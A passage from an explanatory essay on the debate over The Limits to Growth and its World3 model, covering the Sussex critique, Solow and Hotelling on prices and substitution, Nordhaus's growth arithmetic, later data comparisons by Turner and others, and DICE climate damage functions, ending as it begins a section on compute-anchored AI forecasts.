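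Knowing why someone chose a number does not show that it is wrong. Freeman's advice also applies to his own colleagues, whose reruns reflected their confidence in technology. In its reply, the *Limits* team accepted the name Malthusian but did not consider itself gloomy. William Behrens recalled that "we were all optimists", because the team believed people would act on the book. The Sussex group was not unanimous. William Page wrote, as the *Limits* team itself had, that the work showed what could happen if present trends continued without drastic change.

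In their reply, the *Limits* team also accused the Sussex group of attacking "the straw man of perfection". They argued that governments were making decisions with long-term effects every day and should use the best model available rather than wait for a perfect one. That is a good reason to consult an imperfect model, but a weaker reason to ask the world to stop growing because of one, particularly when reasonable changes to its numbers remove the collapse it projects.

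### Other tests in the 1970s

Critics had noticed the sensitivity before the Sussex book. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of the research institute Resources for the Future reviewed *The Limits to Growth* in the *Washington Post* on the day it was launched. In a passage reprinted in the institute's *Limits to the growth debate*, they warned that the results were "very sensitive" to uncertain relationships and that the uncertainty grew the further the simulation ran.

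In August 1972 *Nature* published a paper by Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries subtitled "Social Feedback May Give Hope for the Future". Hecox cites it as a widely reported example of critics who put in "equally plausible" assumptions and got very different results. Social feedback was closer to Jahoda's complaint than the steady progress in the Sussex run was. The same month, in *Science*, Boyd discussed World2 as a dispute about the future between people who trusted technology and people who did not. Allen, at RAND, later reviewed two modified versions of the world model and the standards their makers had used to judge it. She concluded that models of this kind needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

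In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh, whom MacNeil quotes, also found World3 "very sensitive" to small changes. *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a hostile blog post from the Foresight Institute, claims that changing three parameters by 10 percent removes the collapse. The post doesn't name the parameters or cite a study, but the constants that Julien and Freeman list show how this could happen.

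Assume that a third of output goes back into industry and that extraction takes 5 percent of capital. With World3's own lifetime of 14 years and three units of capital per unit of output, industrial capital then grows by

$$\frac{0.333 \times 0.95}{3} - \frac{1}{14} \approx 3.4\%\ \text{a year}$$

Growth falls to about 0.4 percent a year if three numbers each change by 10 percent, so that equipment lasts 12.6 years, a unit of output takes 3.3 units of capital, and people consume 47.3 percent of output, with the extra consumption coming out of investment in industry. Changing the same three numbers by 10 percent in the other direction raises growth to about 6.7 percent.

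In the first case the collapse would disappear, or at least come much later, because industry had almost stopped growing. *Limits* had recommended stopping industrial growth, so a rerun without a collapse does not always show that growth can safely continue. But the calculation also counts against the model, because Kuznets's capital ratios varied by far more than 10 percent. The data on each constant therefore could not show whether industry would stagnate or double every ten years. Only the requirement to match the growth of 1900 to 1970 narrowed the range of possible constants, and nothing in that record guaranteed that they would stay the same afterwards.

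## What did Solow say about substitution and prices?

Robert Solow, who taught economics at MIT, where the World3 team worked, thought people could see what was wrong with the model without rerunning it. Solow (1973), in *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, argued that the collapse in what he called the Doomsday Models was "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion". In these models, the world has finite stocks of resources and a finite capacity to absorb waste, the economy uses them up at an increasing rate, and there is no mechanism by which approaching exhaustion gradually reduces consumption. Any system with those rules will grow until it hits its ceiling and then fall.

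Better data would not have answered Solow's criticism, though they might have answered Nordhaus's. Solow agreed with the modellers that the structure of the model mattered more than its exact numbers, but he thought the structure was wrong.

Solow said that a conclusion can follow quickly from its assumptions and still be true, so the assumptions themselves have to be judged. World3 has one check on resource use, the extra capital needed to mine poor deposits, but it works by making the simulated world poorer after the good ore has gone. Solow had in mind a mechanism that makes people use less while plenty is left, and he thought that prices did this.

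### How a price could ration copper

According to Resources' *Population and natural resource adequacy*, Resources for the Future put world copper consumption at 7.4 million tons in 1968 and the principal commercial resources at 808 million tons. It projected that consumption would reach 20 to 39 million tons a year by 2000. If consumption had grown at a constant rate to either figure and kept growing at that rate, the 808 million tons would have run out between about 2005 and 2016.

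This calculation has a stock and a growing flow, as World3 does, but nobody in it owns the copper. An owner can mine a tonne now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it next year. Let p be the price, c the cost of extraction and r the rate of interest. Owners are indifferent between the two when

$$p_{t+1} - c = (1+r)\,(p_t - c)$$

The economist Harold Hotelling built the theory of exhaustible resources on this idea in 1931. If owners expect a shortage to push next year's price above this level, they hold copper back, which raises today's price. The higher price reduces consumption before the shortage arrives, an effect Solow found missing from the models.

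Suppose, using invented numbers, that copper costs $1,000 a tonne to extract and sells for $1,500, and that the interest rate is 3 percent. The owner's $500 margin grows at the interest rate and reaches about $2,000 after 47 years, so the price doubles to about $3,000. The higher price gives manufacturers a reason to use thinner wire or a different metal. It also encourages scrap dealers to collect more, mining companies to work poorer ore, and inventors to look for alternatives. Eventually the price may reach the cost of a *backstop technology*, a substitute so plentiful that it will not run out in any relevant period, and buyers then switch to the substitute. *Solow on Hotelling* (2010) recounts that uranium-238 was the expected backstop for energy when Solow took up the subject in his Richard T. Ely lecture of December 1973, published in 1974.

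Buyers have to respond strongly to the higher price. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes four times as large in those 47 years. If the doubled price halves the copper used per unit of output, total consumption still doubles. It stays level only if copper per unit of output falls to a quarter of what it was. If buyers respond weakly, owners who foresee the shortage will ask a higher price from the start, and the adjustment will be more painful.

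All of this depends on what owners expect. In the Ely lecture, Solow said that owners who expect the price to rise too slowly will sell faster, which pushes the price down further and encourages waste. If they expect it to rise quickly, they may hoard. Hotelling's result requires a complete set of forward markets, in which people can trade copper for delivery decades ahead, and no such set exists. Solow therefore wanted governments to collect and publish information about reserves, technology and demand. He also suggested conservation subsidies or graduated taxes on extraction, in case private owners discounted the future too heavily.

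### Getting more from each tonne

Solow measured the productivity of resources in recent American history as output per tonne, just as economists measure the productivity of labour as output per hour of work. Angry Bear's *Is the Ecological Salvation of the Human Species at Hand?*, a critical blog post, reports his figures. American gross national product (GNP) roughly doubled between 1950 and 1970, while consumption of iron rose by only 20 percent, of manganese by 30 percent, and of copper, lead and zinc by about a third each. Output per tonne rose by about 2 percent a year for copper, lead and zinc, 2.5 percent for iron and 3 percent for bituminous coal. Oil was the important exception, since GNP per barrel was about the same in 1970 as in 1951.

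Solow concluded that the productivity of natural resources might keep rising exponentially, in which case collapse was no longer inevitable. The figures support that claim but not a stronger one, because productivity gains for all these materials were slower than output growth of about 3.5 percent a year, so consumption was still growing. A stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use, as in World3, lasts about 65 years if use grows as fast as American GNP did, and about 106 years if it grows as fast as American copper consumption did. Gains at the 1950 to 1970 rate would therefore delay exhaustion by about four decades. Avoiding exhaustion would require faster gains, as the Sussex group had assumed in its reruns.

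The figures also provide little evidence about the effect of prices. Nordhaus later plotted mineral prices relative to wages from 1870 onwards. Iron ore and lead became cheaper relative to wages until about 1970, so rising scarcity prices can hardly have led American firms to get more output from each tonne. General technical progress or a shift towards services is a more likely cause. Either might continue, but neither responds to approaching exhaustion.

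Using a resource more efficiently can even increase its consumption. *Denial, Then and Now* (2015), another blog post against Solow, cites William Stanley Jevons, who argued in his nineteenth-century book *The Coal Question* that economical use of fuel leads people to burn more of it. Suppose a new furnace halves the coal needed for a tonne of iron. Iron becomes cheaper, and if people buy more than twice as much of it, coal consumption rises. This *rebound* is a problem for Solow's productivity figures, but a much smaller one for price feedback. If producers build the better furnace because coal has become more expensive, the higher price of coal also discourages people from buying iron.

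### The elasticity of substitution

How much a higher price achieves depends on how easily people can use something else. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. For capital K and resources R, with prices $p_K$ and $p_R$, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\%\ \text{change in } K/R}{\%\ \text{change in } p_R/p_K}$$

If resources become 1 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 1 percent more capital per tonne of resources, the elasticity of substitution is one. If firms cannot change the proportions at all, it is zero. Economists apply the same measure to machines and people.

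The table below shows why one is the dividing line. It gives the capital needed to keep output at its present level as resource use falls, with present amounts of both set to 1. The calculation uses production weights of 0.9 for capital and 0.1 for resources.

| Resource use | Capital needed, elasticity 2 | Capital needed, elasticity 1 | Capital needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
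| 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.29 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 1.23 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output in this example is 1/(0.9/K + 0.1/R), so it cannot exceed ten times R, however much capital people add. With an elasticity of one, output per tonne of resources has no ceiling, though production still needs some resources. With an elasticity of two, people could produce output without any resources.

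The Ely lecture and a companion paper of 1974 both depend on this distinction. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, recounts Solow saying that he had been "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth* and wanted to know what economic theory implied about exhaustible resources. In the lecture he said that the seriousness of exhaustion depends on how likely resource-saving technical progress is and how easy substitution is. If substitution is very easy, he said, there is "in principle no 'problem'" and the world can get along without natural resources. Fix (2020) uses this passage as the epigraph of a working paper, *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* The claim is conditional, and the companion paper also covers the opposite case. If output per tonne has an upper limit, a finite stock can produce only a finite amount of output, and the only level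 of consumption that people can maintain forever is zero.

Solow then studied the borderline case, an elasticity of one, with a constant population and no technical progress. His production function was $Q = K^{\alpha}R^{\beta}L^{\gamma}$, where L is labour and the exponents sum to one. He proved that people can consume a constant amount for ever if α is greater than β, that is, if capital matters more in production than resources do.

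A short calculation shows why. Suppose people add the same amount of capital, I, every year to an initial stock $K_0$. To keep output constant, resource use can fall from its initial level $R_0$ along the path

$$R(t) = R_0\left(1+\frac{I\,t}{K_0}\right)^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

If α is greater than β, total use over all future time is finite, and equals

$$R_0\times\frac{K_0}{I}\times\frac{1}{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

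If α is 0.2, β is 0.1, capital equals three years' output, and people invest a tenth of output each year, then the total amount of materials used over all time is 30 times present yearly use. World3 starts with a stock of 250 times yearly use and still collapses. On these assumptions, the world could maintain its output forever with a small fraction of that stock, but after a thousand years it would be using less than a thousandth of the materials it uses each year today.

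Joseph Stiglitz, who published a similar model in the same journal issue, explained in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979) why it is hard to tell which column of the table describes the real world. The answer depends on the elasticity when resources are nearly gone, and nobody has observed an economy in that state. In the row where resource use has halved, the three columns differ by only a few percent. Stiglitz did have some indirect evidence that substitution was not difficult. If it were, the share of national income spent on a scarce resource should rise sharply, and over the previous hundred years this had not happened for most resources. Land's share had even fallen, from as much as 50 percent in the past, although far more people lived on the same area. A pessimist could answer that substitution gets harder as scarcity increases, and Stiglitz suspected that the data were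 too imprecise to settle the argument.

### How much progress is enough?

Nordhaus returned to the question in 1992 with a model that included a fixed supply of land. He assumed an elasticity of substitution of one between all inputs, so each input keeps a constant share of income: 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital, 0.1 for land and 0.1 for natural resources. In the model, population and the labour force grow at a rate n, and technical progress raises output from the same inputs at a rate h. People use up a fraction μ of the remaining resources each year, so resource use falls at the rate μ. Capital grows as fast as output.

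The growth of output, $g_Y$, is the sum of technical progress and the growth of each input multiplied by its share:

$$g_Y = h + 0.6\,n - 0.1\,\mu + 0.2\,g_Y$$

Moving the last term to the left, dividing by 0.8 and subtracting population growth gives the growth of income per head:

$$g = \frac{h - 0.2\,n - 0.1\,\mu}{0.8}$$

Nordhaus set n at 1 percent and μ at 0.5 percent. Income per head then rises as long as

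$$h > 0.2\times1\% + 0.1\times0.5\% = 0.25\%\ \text{a year}$$

Technical progress in developed countries had historically run at 1 to 2 percent a year, at least four times the 0.25 percent threshold. Most of that threshold comes from population growth on fixed land, and only a fifth comes from resource depletion. Even with no technical progress, income per head would fall by about 0.3 percent a year and take some 220 years to halve, whereas World3 projects a sudden collapse.

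The apparently comfortable margin depends on the assumed elasticity. If the elasticity is below one, the slowest-growing input's share of income rises towards 100 percent. If resources' share reached 100 percent, the threshold in the same formula would become n + μ, or 1.5 percent a year, which is in the middle of the historical range. That would take a long time, but an economy that easily passes Nordhaus's test today could fail it later even if its rate of progress stayed the same.

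### Four ways to fail

Nordhaus listed four "lethal conditions", each of which leads to stagnation, decline or collapse without suitable technical progress, and said that World3 met all of them. He called an input *essential* if its elasticity of substitution is below one.

| Lethal condition | What happens without technical progress |
|---|---|
| Natural resources are essential | Output eventually shrinks as fast as resource use |
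| Land is essential for food | Output stops growing, and output per head falls as fast as population grows |
| Higher income makes population grow | Income stays at subsistence level; if resources are also essential, the population dwindles to extinction |
| Pollution rises in proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above a threshold | Output hits a ceiling, and output per head falls as population grows |

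The ceiling in the last row follows from the way pollution accumulates. Let P be the stock of pollution, ν the emissions for each unit of output, and a the fraction that nature removes each year. The stock stops growing when νY = aP, so if P must stay below a catastrophic level P*, the highest output the world can sustain is

$$Y^* = \frac{a\,P^*}{\nu}$$

Nordhaus illustrated this with carbon dioxide. If doubling its concentration caused a catastrophe and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world could sustain output only about a quarter above its 1992 level. He did not think anyone had shown these conditions to be realistic. In this case, technical progress would raise the limit only if it lowered ν.

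The one-time remedies in *The Limits to Growth* did not remove any of these conditions, because they did not change the elasticities or the rate of technical progress.

On the central question, though, Nordhaus was more cautious than his tone suggests. He wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen, because that was an empirical question. He also noted a limit of Solow's mechanism: "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." A rising copper price will spread the remaining copper over more years and encourage people to look for a substitute, but it cannot guarantee that they will find one.

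### Harms without a price

Solow did not think that prices worked everywhere, and he wrote that his criticism was "not an argument for laissez-faire". He argued that factories and drivers pollute too much because they pay nothing for using the air and water to carry away their waste. The environment's capacity to absorb waste is scarce, but nobody owns it, so it has no price that could rise as it is used up. In the real world, then, pollution also lacked the price feedback that Solow found missing from the models.

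Solow wanted governments to charge polluters for what they discharge. The charge would make polluting goods more expensive, give producers a reason to clean up, and raise money for further improvements. He expected the cost of pollution control to be modest. The United States spent about $8.5 billion on it in 1970, or 1 percent of GNP, and he thought an active policy might cost $50 billion a year by 2000, about 2 percent of GNP. He thought stopping growth would be a poor alternative because it would only hold emissions at their current level, when people wanted to cut them to a third or a half of that.

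If output grows by 4 percent a year, as Solow assumed, growth would cancel a single cut in emissions to a third of their level in 28 years, as it did with single cuts in the *Limits* runs. A charge that rises over time could keep emissions down, but someone has to raise it. Nordhaus reported that legislators had not been persuaded to adopt such taxes, and that studies had found the actual regulations badly designed and far more costly than their benefits justified. A price on pollution therefore requires a political decision, which is subject to the delays that *Limits* had warned about.

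*Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book*, a blog post by an admirer of *Limits*, reprints long extracts from Solow on pollution. The blogger credits Solow with reading what he criticised, but objects that some pollution violates people's liberty and that markets based on it are coercive, not free.

### Can capital replace materials?

The most fundamental objection came from Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist at Vanderbilt University, and his former student Herman Daly, who did not accept that capital can replace materials indefinitely. In Smith's volume, Georgescu-Roegen called the constant-output result a "conjuring trick". He argued that in production, agents such as workers and machines turn some materials into others. Better machines can reduce waste, but they cannot create the materials they work on or are made of. Solow's path requires an ever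 larger stock of capital, and making that capital uses up resources too.

In the earlier example, suppose that making each year's new capital always takes a tenth of the resources that the whole economy uses today. Georgescu-Roegen is then right that constant output cannot last for ever, because total resource use is no longer finite. With World3's 250-year stock, however, the resources would last about 2,200 years. They would run out sooner if machines wore out, which they do not in Solow's model, and later if people recycled materials. Solow acknowledged in the Ely lecture that recycling has limits, since nobody recovers a whole pound of copper from a pound in use.

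Georgescu-Roegen didn't side with the World3 team either. According to Angry Bear, he thought the greatest sin of *Limits* was its exclusive focus on exponential growth, which encouraged the belief that a stationary economy would be safe, even though a stationary economy also uses up a finite stock. He also doubted that markets could share resources fairly between generations. The true value of something irreplaceable, he wrote, is its price at an auction open to everyone with an interest in it, and people not yet born cannot bid. Stiglitz had argued that each owner sells to a later owner, so the interests of future buyers affect today's price. Georgescu-Roegen answered that owners look ahead about thirty years at most.

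Daly restated the criticism in *Ecological Economics* in 1997, and the editors invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond (*Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, 1997). In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Economists write them as if they extended to infinity, he said, but "no one takes these limits seriously". Within that period, capital can save resources even though it is made from resources. More precise machines waste less, and a soda can made in 1997 contained far less aluminium than one made a few years earlier.

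This reply answers the physical objection by giving up the claim about infinite time. That is sensible, and the economists can still argue against the twenty-first-century collapse that *Limits* had predicted. But a claim about the next 50 years needs evidence about those years, which a proof about infinite time does not provide. Stiglitz had earlier put the burden on the pessimists to show that elasticities were low. Georgescu-Roegen replied that this would be reasonable only if the optimists had already shown that elasticities were high.

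Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim, and his criticism of the economists resembles their criticism of World3. When Solow explained substitution in words, he meant replacing oil with coal or solar energy, buying goods that need fewer resources, or installing machines that save fuel. His model had one kind of resource, one kind of output and one kind of capital, so it could not represent them separately. The exponents of his formula combined all three kinds of substitution, and he had chosen that formula because the answer would have been trivial without it.

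## How have World3 and its critics fared since the 1970s?

Both sides made claims about the decades after 1972, more than five of which have now passed. Several researchers have compared World3's runs with what happened. Economists have checked their own side's claims less often, though Nordhaus did so in a 1992 paper, which Robert Stavins and Martin Weitzman commented on.

### Thirty years of data

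In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared independent data for 1970 to 2000 with the original standard run, the run with all the technical remedies, and the stabilised world in which growth stops. He left out the years before 1970 because the modellers had used them for calibration. He knew of no earlier comparison between the original runs and independent data.

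Nobody measures some of World3's variables directly, so he had to choose substitutes.

| Variable | Data | Standard run in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | United Nations figures | Close |
| Birth and death rates | United Nations figures | Both too high |
| Services per head | Electricity use; literacy | Close to electricity use, well above literacy |
| Food per head | Calories supplied | About 5 percent off |
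| Industrial output per head | United Nations index | Within 15 percent |
| Resources remaining | High and low estimates for fossil fuels | Slightly below the low estimate |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million (ppm) | About 15 percent off |

The other two runs did worse, overestimating food and services and giving less than half the measured pollution. Turner concluded that the world was following the standard run. In CSIRO's press release, *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008), he said that "the main claims against the modelling are false". He was right that one of them, the claim that *Limits* had predicted a collapse by 2000, was false, since every run he examined was still growing in that year.

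The fit is less impressive in detail. Population matches only because errors in births and deaths cancel out, which undercuts Turner's argument that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread and cause visible discrepancies elsewhere. The pollution result depends on how much Turner subtracted from the carbon dioxide data. He subtracted 300 ppm because World3 starts with no pollution in 1900. Carbon dioxide rose from about 326 ppm in 1970 to about 370 in 2000, so the part above 300 grew 2.7-fold, against a little more than threefold in the run. If he had subtracted the pre-industrial level of about 280 ppm, the remainder would have only doubled, and the run would have been more than 50 percent too high.

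### Why the growth years say little about a collapse

A larger problem is that the data cover only the years of growth, and many models that predict no collapse also fit those years. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people and was adding about 75 million a year. Adding the same number each year gives 5.95 billion in 2000, about 3 percent below the actual figure.

World3's own equations make the early years especially uninformative. Extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half of the original resources are gone. Only then does the share climb, reaching 60 percent when a quarter is left. Before the halfway point, a world with little ore behaves just like a world with plenty. If use starts at u a year and grows at a rate g, and people can use an amount C before reaching that point, the time they have is

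$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\,C}{u}\right)$$

In World3's standard run, the stock of nonrenewable resources in 1970 was 250 times that year's use and 95 percent of the original stock. Half the original stock would be gone after further use totaling about 118 times the 1970 amount. If use grows at 4 percent a year, that happens in about 2014. It happens in about 2030 if the original stock was twice as large, and in about 2069 if it was ten times as large. These dates ignore the rest of the model, but they show why data that stop in 2000 are not enough to distinguish the three cases.

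Turner's resource estimates had the same difficulty. His low estimate was that 76 percent of the original fossil fuels remained in 2000, and his high estimate was 91 percent. The high estimate closely matched the World3 run with effectively unlimited resources.

Turner accepted that full confirmation would need either the collapse itself or advance agreement that World3's thresholds were accurate. He still thought the data gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. That is too strong, because the comparison provides no evidence about how the standard run ends. It shows only that the world had not achieved the sweeping technical gains assumed in the all-remedies run, which is a reason to discard those assumptions.

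### Three studies and three best fits

Later comparisons gave different answers about which run the world was following. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington, an analyst at the consulting firm KPMG, used the 2005 version of World3 and added a run with doubled resources. She covered ten variables and found that this run and the all-remedies run fitted best. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only the doubled-resources run ends in a collapse, caused by pollution. The stabilised world fitted worst, though she noted that the differences were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant". Live Science reported the study under the headline *Society is right on track for a global collapse*, which describes only one of the two best-fitting runs.

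Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tried to improve the fit by adjusting 35 selected parameters. A program varied them one at a time, keeping each change that brought the 2005 model closer to eight data series. They scored the fit by dividing the typical error by the average of the data, so lower is better. For five of the eight series, they compared yearly rates of change instead of levels, which produces higher scores.

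| Variable | Recalibrated | Standard run | Doubled resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Food per head | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Pollution | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Resources | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Services per head | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Human welfare | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

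The standard run fit the data only slightly better than the run with doubled resources, so Nebel and colleagues placed the real world somewhere between the two. Recalibrating the model cut the total error by 18 percent, although the fit for food, resources and welfare got worse. The recalibrated model still projected a collapse caused by resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent, which would mean more workers than working-age people. The time needed to develop urban and industrial land fell from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The new lifetime of industrial equipment, 15 years, is close to World3's original figure of 14. It appears as the largest change only because it is compared with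 a value of 2 years, and industry could not have grown at all with equipment that wore out that quickly.

Nordhaus had complained that Forrester's numbers did not come from data. A program chose the recalibrated numbers to fit data, but they include a labour force of 102 percent, which nobody measured. Because the search used the last fifty years of data, those data can no longer validate the result. Nebel and colleagues said that their recalibration was valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because social and economic relationships would rearrange themselves in a collapse, and that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak.

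### Dates that have come and gone

A collapse is easier to test for when it has a date. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, wrote that in the standard run industrial output per head begins to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020 and population falls after about 2030. He asked whether the global financial crisis was already related to the breakdown through the rising cost of getting oil. The economist John Quiggin thought naming 2015 was "a pretty big call" with the year less than four months away. Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, reposted that comment a year later and reopened the discussion.

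The decline did not happen. Eight years later, Nebel and colleagues found that industrial production was growing more slowly but had not reached a turning point. Death rates rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, but this was because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers acknowledged that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events.

The 1992 sequel did worse. Nordhaus recorded that food per head in its baseline run begins a 40 percent fall in 1994. Industrial output per head peaks in about 2010 and then falls by about 4 percent a year. The world's actual food supply per head has risen by roughly a tenth since 1994. Although the modellers could reply that a run is not a forecast, they described this one as the path of a world without major policy change, and in 2021 Herrington still found the world far from the stabilised run, which assumed such changes.

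The window of 2024 to 2030 is still open, but even sympathetic observers have become cautious about it. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a post that discusses Berndt Warm's work with the recalibrated program, reports that an expected slump in the economy, including car sales, had not occurred. It concludes that the program can provide only rough guidelines. *Limits to Growth Update*, also by a supporter, says that Warm's figures on vehicle production seemed to validate the direction of World3's runs, because production per head was flattening. But production per head can also flatten because most people who want a car already have one.

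Other defenders no longer depend on World3's curves. In *50 years after the limits to growth report*, Kallis and Hickel summarised a 2025 review that they and others published in *Lancet Planetary Health*. It found increasing evidence that continuous growth is incompatible with the wellbeing of the planet, and that everyone could live decently on a fraction of current output. These claims may be true, but they are about harm and fairness, and World3's food and industry curves could be wrong without affecting them.

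### The critics' record on resources

The critics did better on minerals. In his comment on Nordhaus's 1992 paper, Stavins pointed out that, by the estimates in *Limits*, gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already have run out. They had not, because reserves had grown, buyers had switched materials and recycling had increased.

Turner objected to this kind of criticism because critics quoted only the shorter lifetimes in the *Limits* table, which were based on known reserves. The complaint was fair in 1992, but it is weaker now. The table's other column assumed five times the known reserves and, starting from about 1970, gave gold 29 years, silver 42, copper 48 and petroleum 50. Those dates have passed too, and the world still extracts all four.

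Price trends were partly similar. Relative to wages, oil and coal prices fell by at least 80% between 1880 and 1970. The decline then mostly stopped. Zinc and standing timber became much more expensive after 1970, though most prices fell again in the 1980s. Nordhaus concluded that there had been no major turn towards resource scarcity, but his data ended in 1989, before oil and metal prices rose steeply in the 2000s.

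Mining productivity had also held up better than World3's logic would suggest. If the effect of poorer deposits had outweighed that of better technology, output per hour would have fallen. Between 1973 and 1989 it rose by 6 percent a year in American copper mines and 4.3 percent in iron mines, compared with 0.7 percent in nonfarm business. The exception was oil and gas, where productivity fell by 9.3 percent a year until 1982, much as World3's modellers would have expected, and then rose by 3.2 percent a year.

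Falling prices are weaker evidence against future scarcity than they seem. Stavins cited theoretical work by the economist Robert Pindyck showing that a resource's price is likely to fall while exploration and technology improve, then rise as both run into diminishing returns. Margaret Slade then found this U shape for many resources. A century of falling prices therefore fits both a resource that will never become scarce and one whose price will later rise. Turner's comparison has the same weakness, but the critics have the advantage that they did not predict a sudden break at a particular time.

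### How large is the drag?

Nordhaus estimated how much resource limits would reduce the world's income in 2050, compared with a world where resources stayed as abundant as in 1980 and at the same prices.

| Source of drag | Loss of output in 2050 (%) | Slower growth, 1980–2050 (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3 | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6 | 0.052 |
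| Greenhouse warming | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0 | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4 | 0.309 |

The total is close to the quarter-point threshold from his simple growth model. It would reduce growth in income per head from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year, so people would still become much richer. He called the figures extremely tentative and said they left out plagues and the loss of tropical forests.

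Weitzman, also an economist, thought the pollution figure was too low in principle because Nordhaus had counted only what society spends on cleaning up. If cleanup works poorly, it is efficient to produce less as well, and that lost output does not appear in any accounts. Weitzman calculated that the true drag could be two or three times the spending. His correction raises the total in the table to between 0.35 and 0.40 points, which he acknowledged changes little. His own central estimate was near Nordhaus's, but with a wider margin of error. He added that classical economists had once expected limited land to end growth, and asked why the profession, having reversed itself so completely in a century, should not do so again.

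Stavins argued that overshoot and collapse does make sense for living species. Below a certain number, some populations shrink even without hunting, because the survivors rarely find mates. Hunters could wipe out the passenger pigeon without shooting every bird, and blue whales were still declining in 1992 despite an international ban on hunting them since 1965. Nobody owns such animals, so no rising price protects them. Solow had made the same exception for pollution.

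### Carbon dioxide

The critics look weakest on the climate. *The Limits to Growth* projected that carbon dioxide would reach 380 ppm by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. The projected increase since 1970 was about a quarter too large, which is still good for a thirty-year projection. But the projection came from a separate calculation of how carbon moves between air, oceans and living things, not from World3, which had only a single pollution variable.

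Economists were slower to take global warming seriously. By 1992, Nordhaus thought limits to growth were more likely to come from wastes than from scarce minerals, but he put the cost of warming by the mid-21st century at 0 to 2 percent of world income. He said a tax of $5 to $10 per ton of carbon was the most his studies could justify, and that the European Community's proposed $100 would be "much worse than nothing". In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017), he estimated the harm from each extra ton of carbon dioxide at $31, which is about $114 per ton of carbon, or roughly $75 in 1990 prices. Changes in his damage estimates explain only part of the increase, because he had also revised other parts of the model.

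### The data charge against DICE

That model was DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and which helped him win the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. It links a growth model like Solow's to a simple climate model. Output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. The last step depends on a *damage function*, which gives the share of output lost at each temperature. In the 2016 version, with T as warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, it was

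$$D = 0.00236\,T^2$$

so 3 °C of warming costs about 2.1 percent of output.

Pindyck, whose work on resource prices Stavins had cited, attacked such models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He called their account of damages "completely ad hoc", with no basis in theory or evidence, and concluded that the models were close to useless for judging policy. He argued that economists had some data on the effects of small temperature differences but none on a world 5 °C warmer, and that they had chosen a squared temperature term for convenience. His charge resembles Nordhaus's against Forrester.

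Nordhaus had studies to support his coefficient, which he had not found for World2's curves, but he filled the gaps with judgement. In 1991 he classed 87 percent of American output as coming from activities that climate hardly affects. He estimated the measurable damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about a quarter of a percent of income, then raised this to about 1 percent to account for everything he had not measured. The 2016 version of DICE still added 25 percent for omitted harms. Over three decades, DICE's figure for the damage at 3 °C rose from 1.3 percent of output to 3.1 percent.

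Weitzman showed how much the shape of the curve matters in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012). He kept a version of Nordhaus's curve and added a term that is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast at high ones:

$$D = 1-\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2+\left(\frac{T}{6.081}\right)^{6.754}}$$

| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus's curve | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
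|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |

The world has warmed by less than 2 °C, and the two curves are almost identical in that range, so the economic record cannot show which is right. In the same way, the years of growth could not show whether World3 was right about collapse. Weitzman had no measurements at 6 °C either. He picked a loss of 50 percent because he thought 8 percent was far too small for a planet so different from any that people have lived on.

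## How do compute-anchored forecasts of AI work?

A compute-anchored forecast estimates when developers will be able to put as much compute into one training run as the AI being forecast requires. The compute they can put into a run grows as they spend more and as each dollar buys more compute. In World3, by contrast, trouble starts when a stock of resources runs low.

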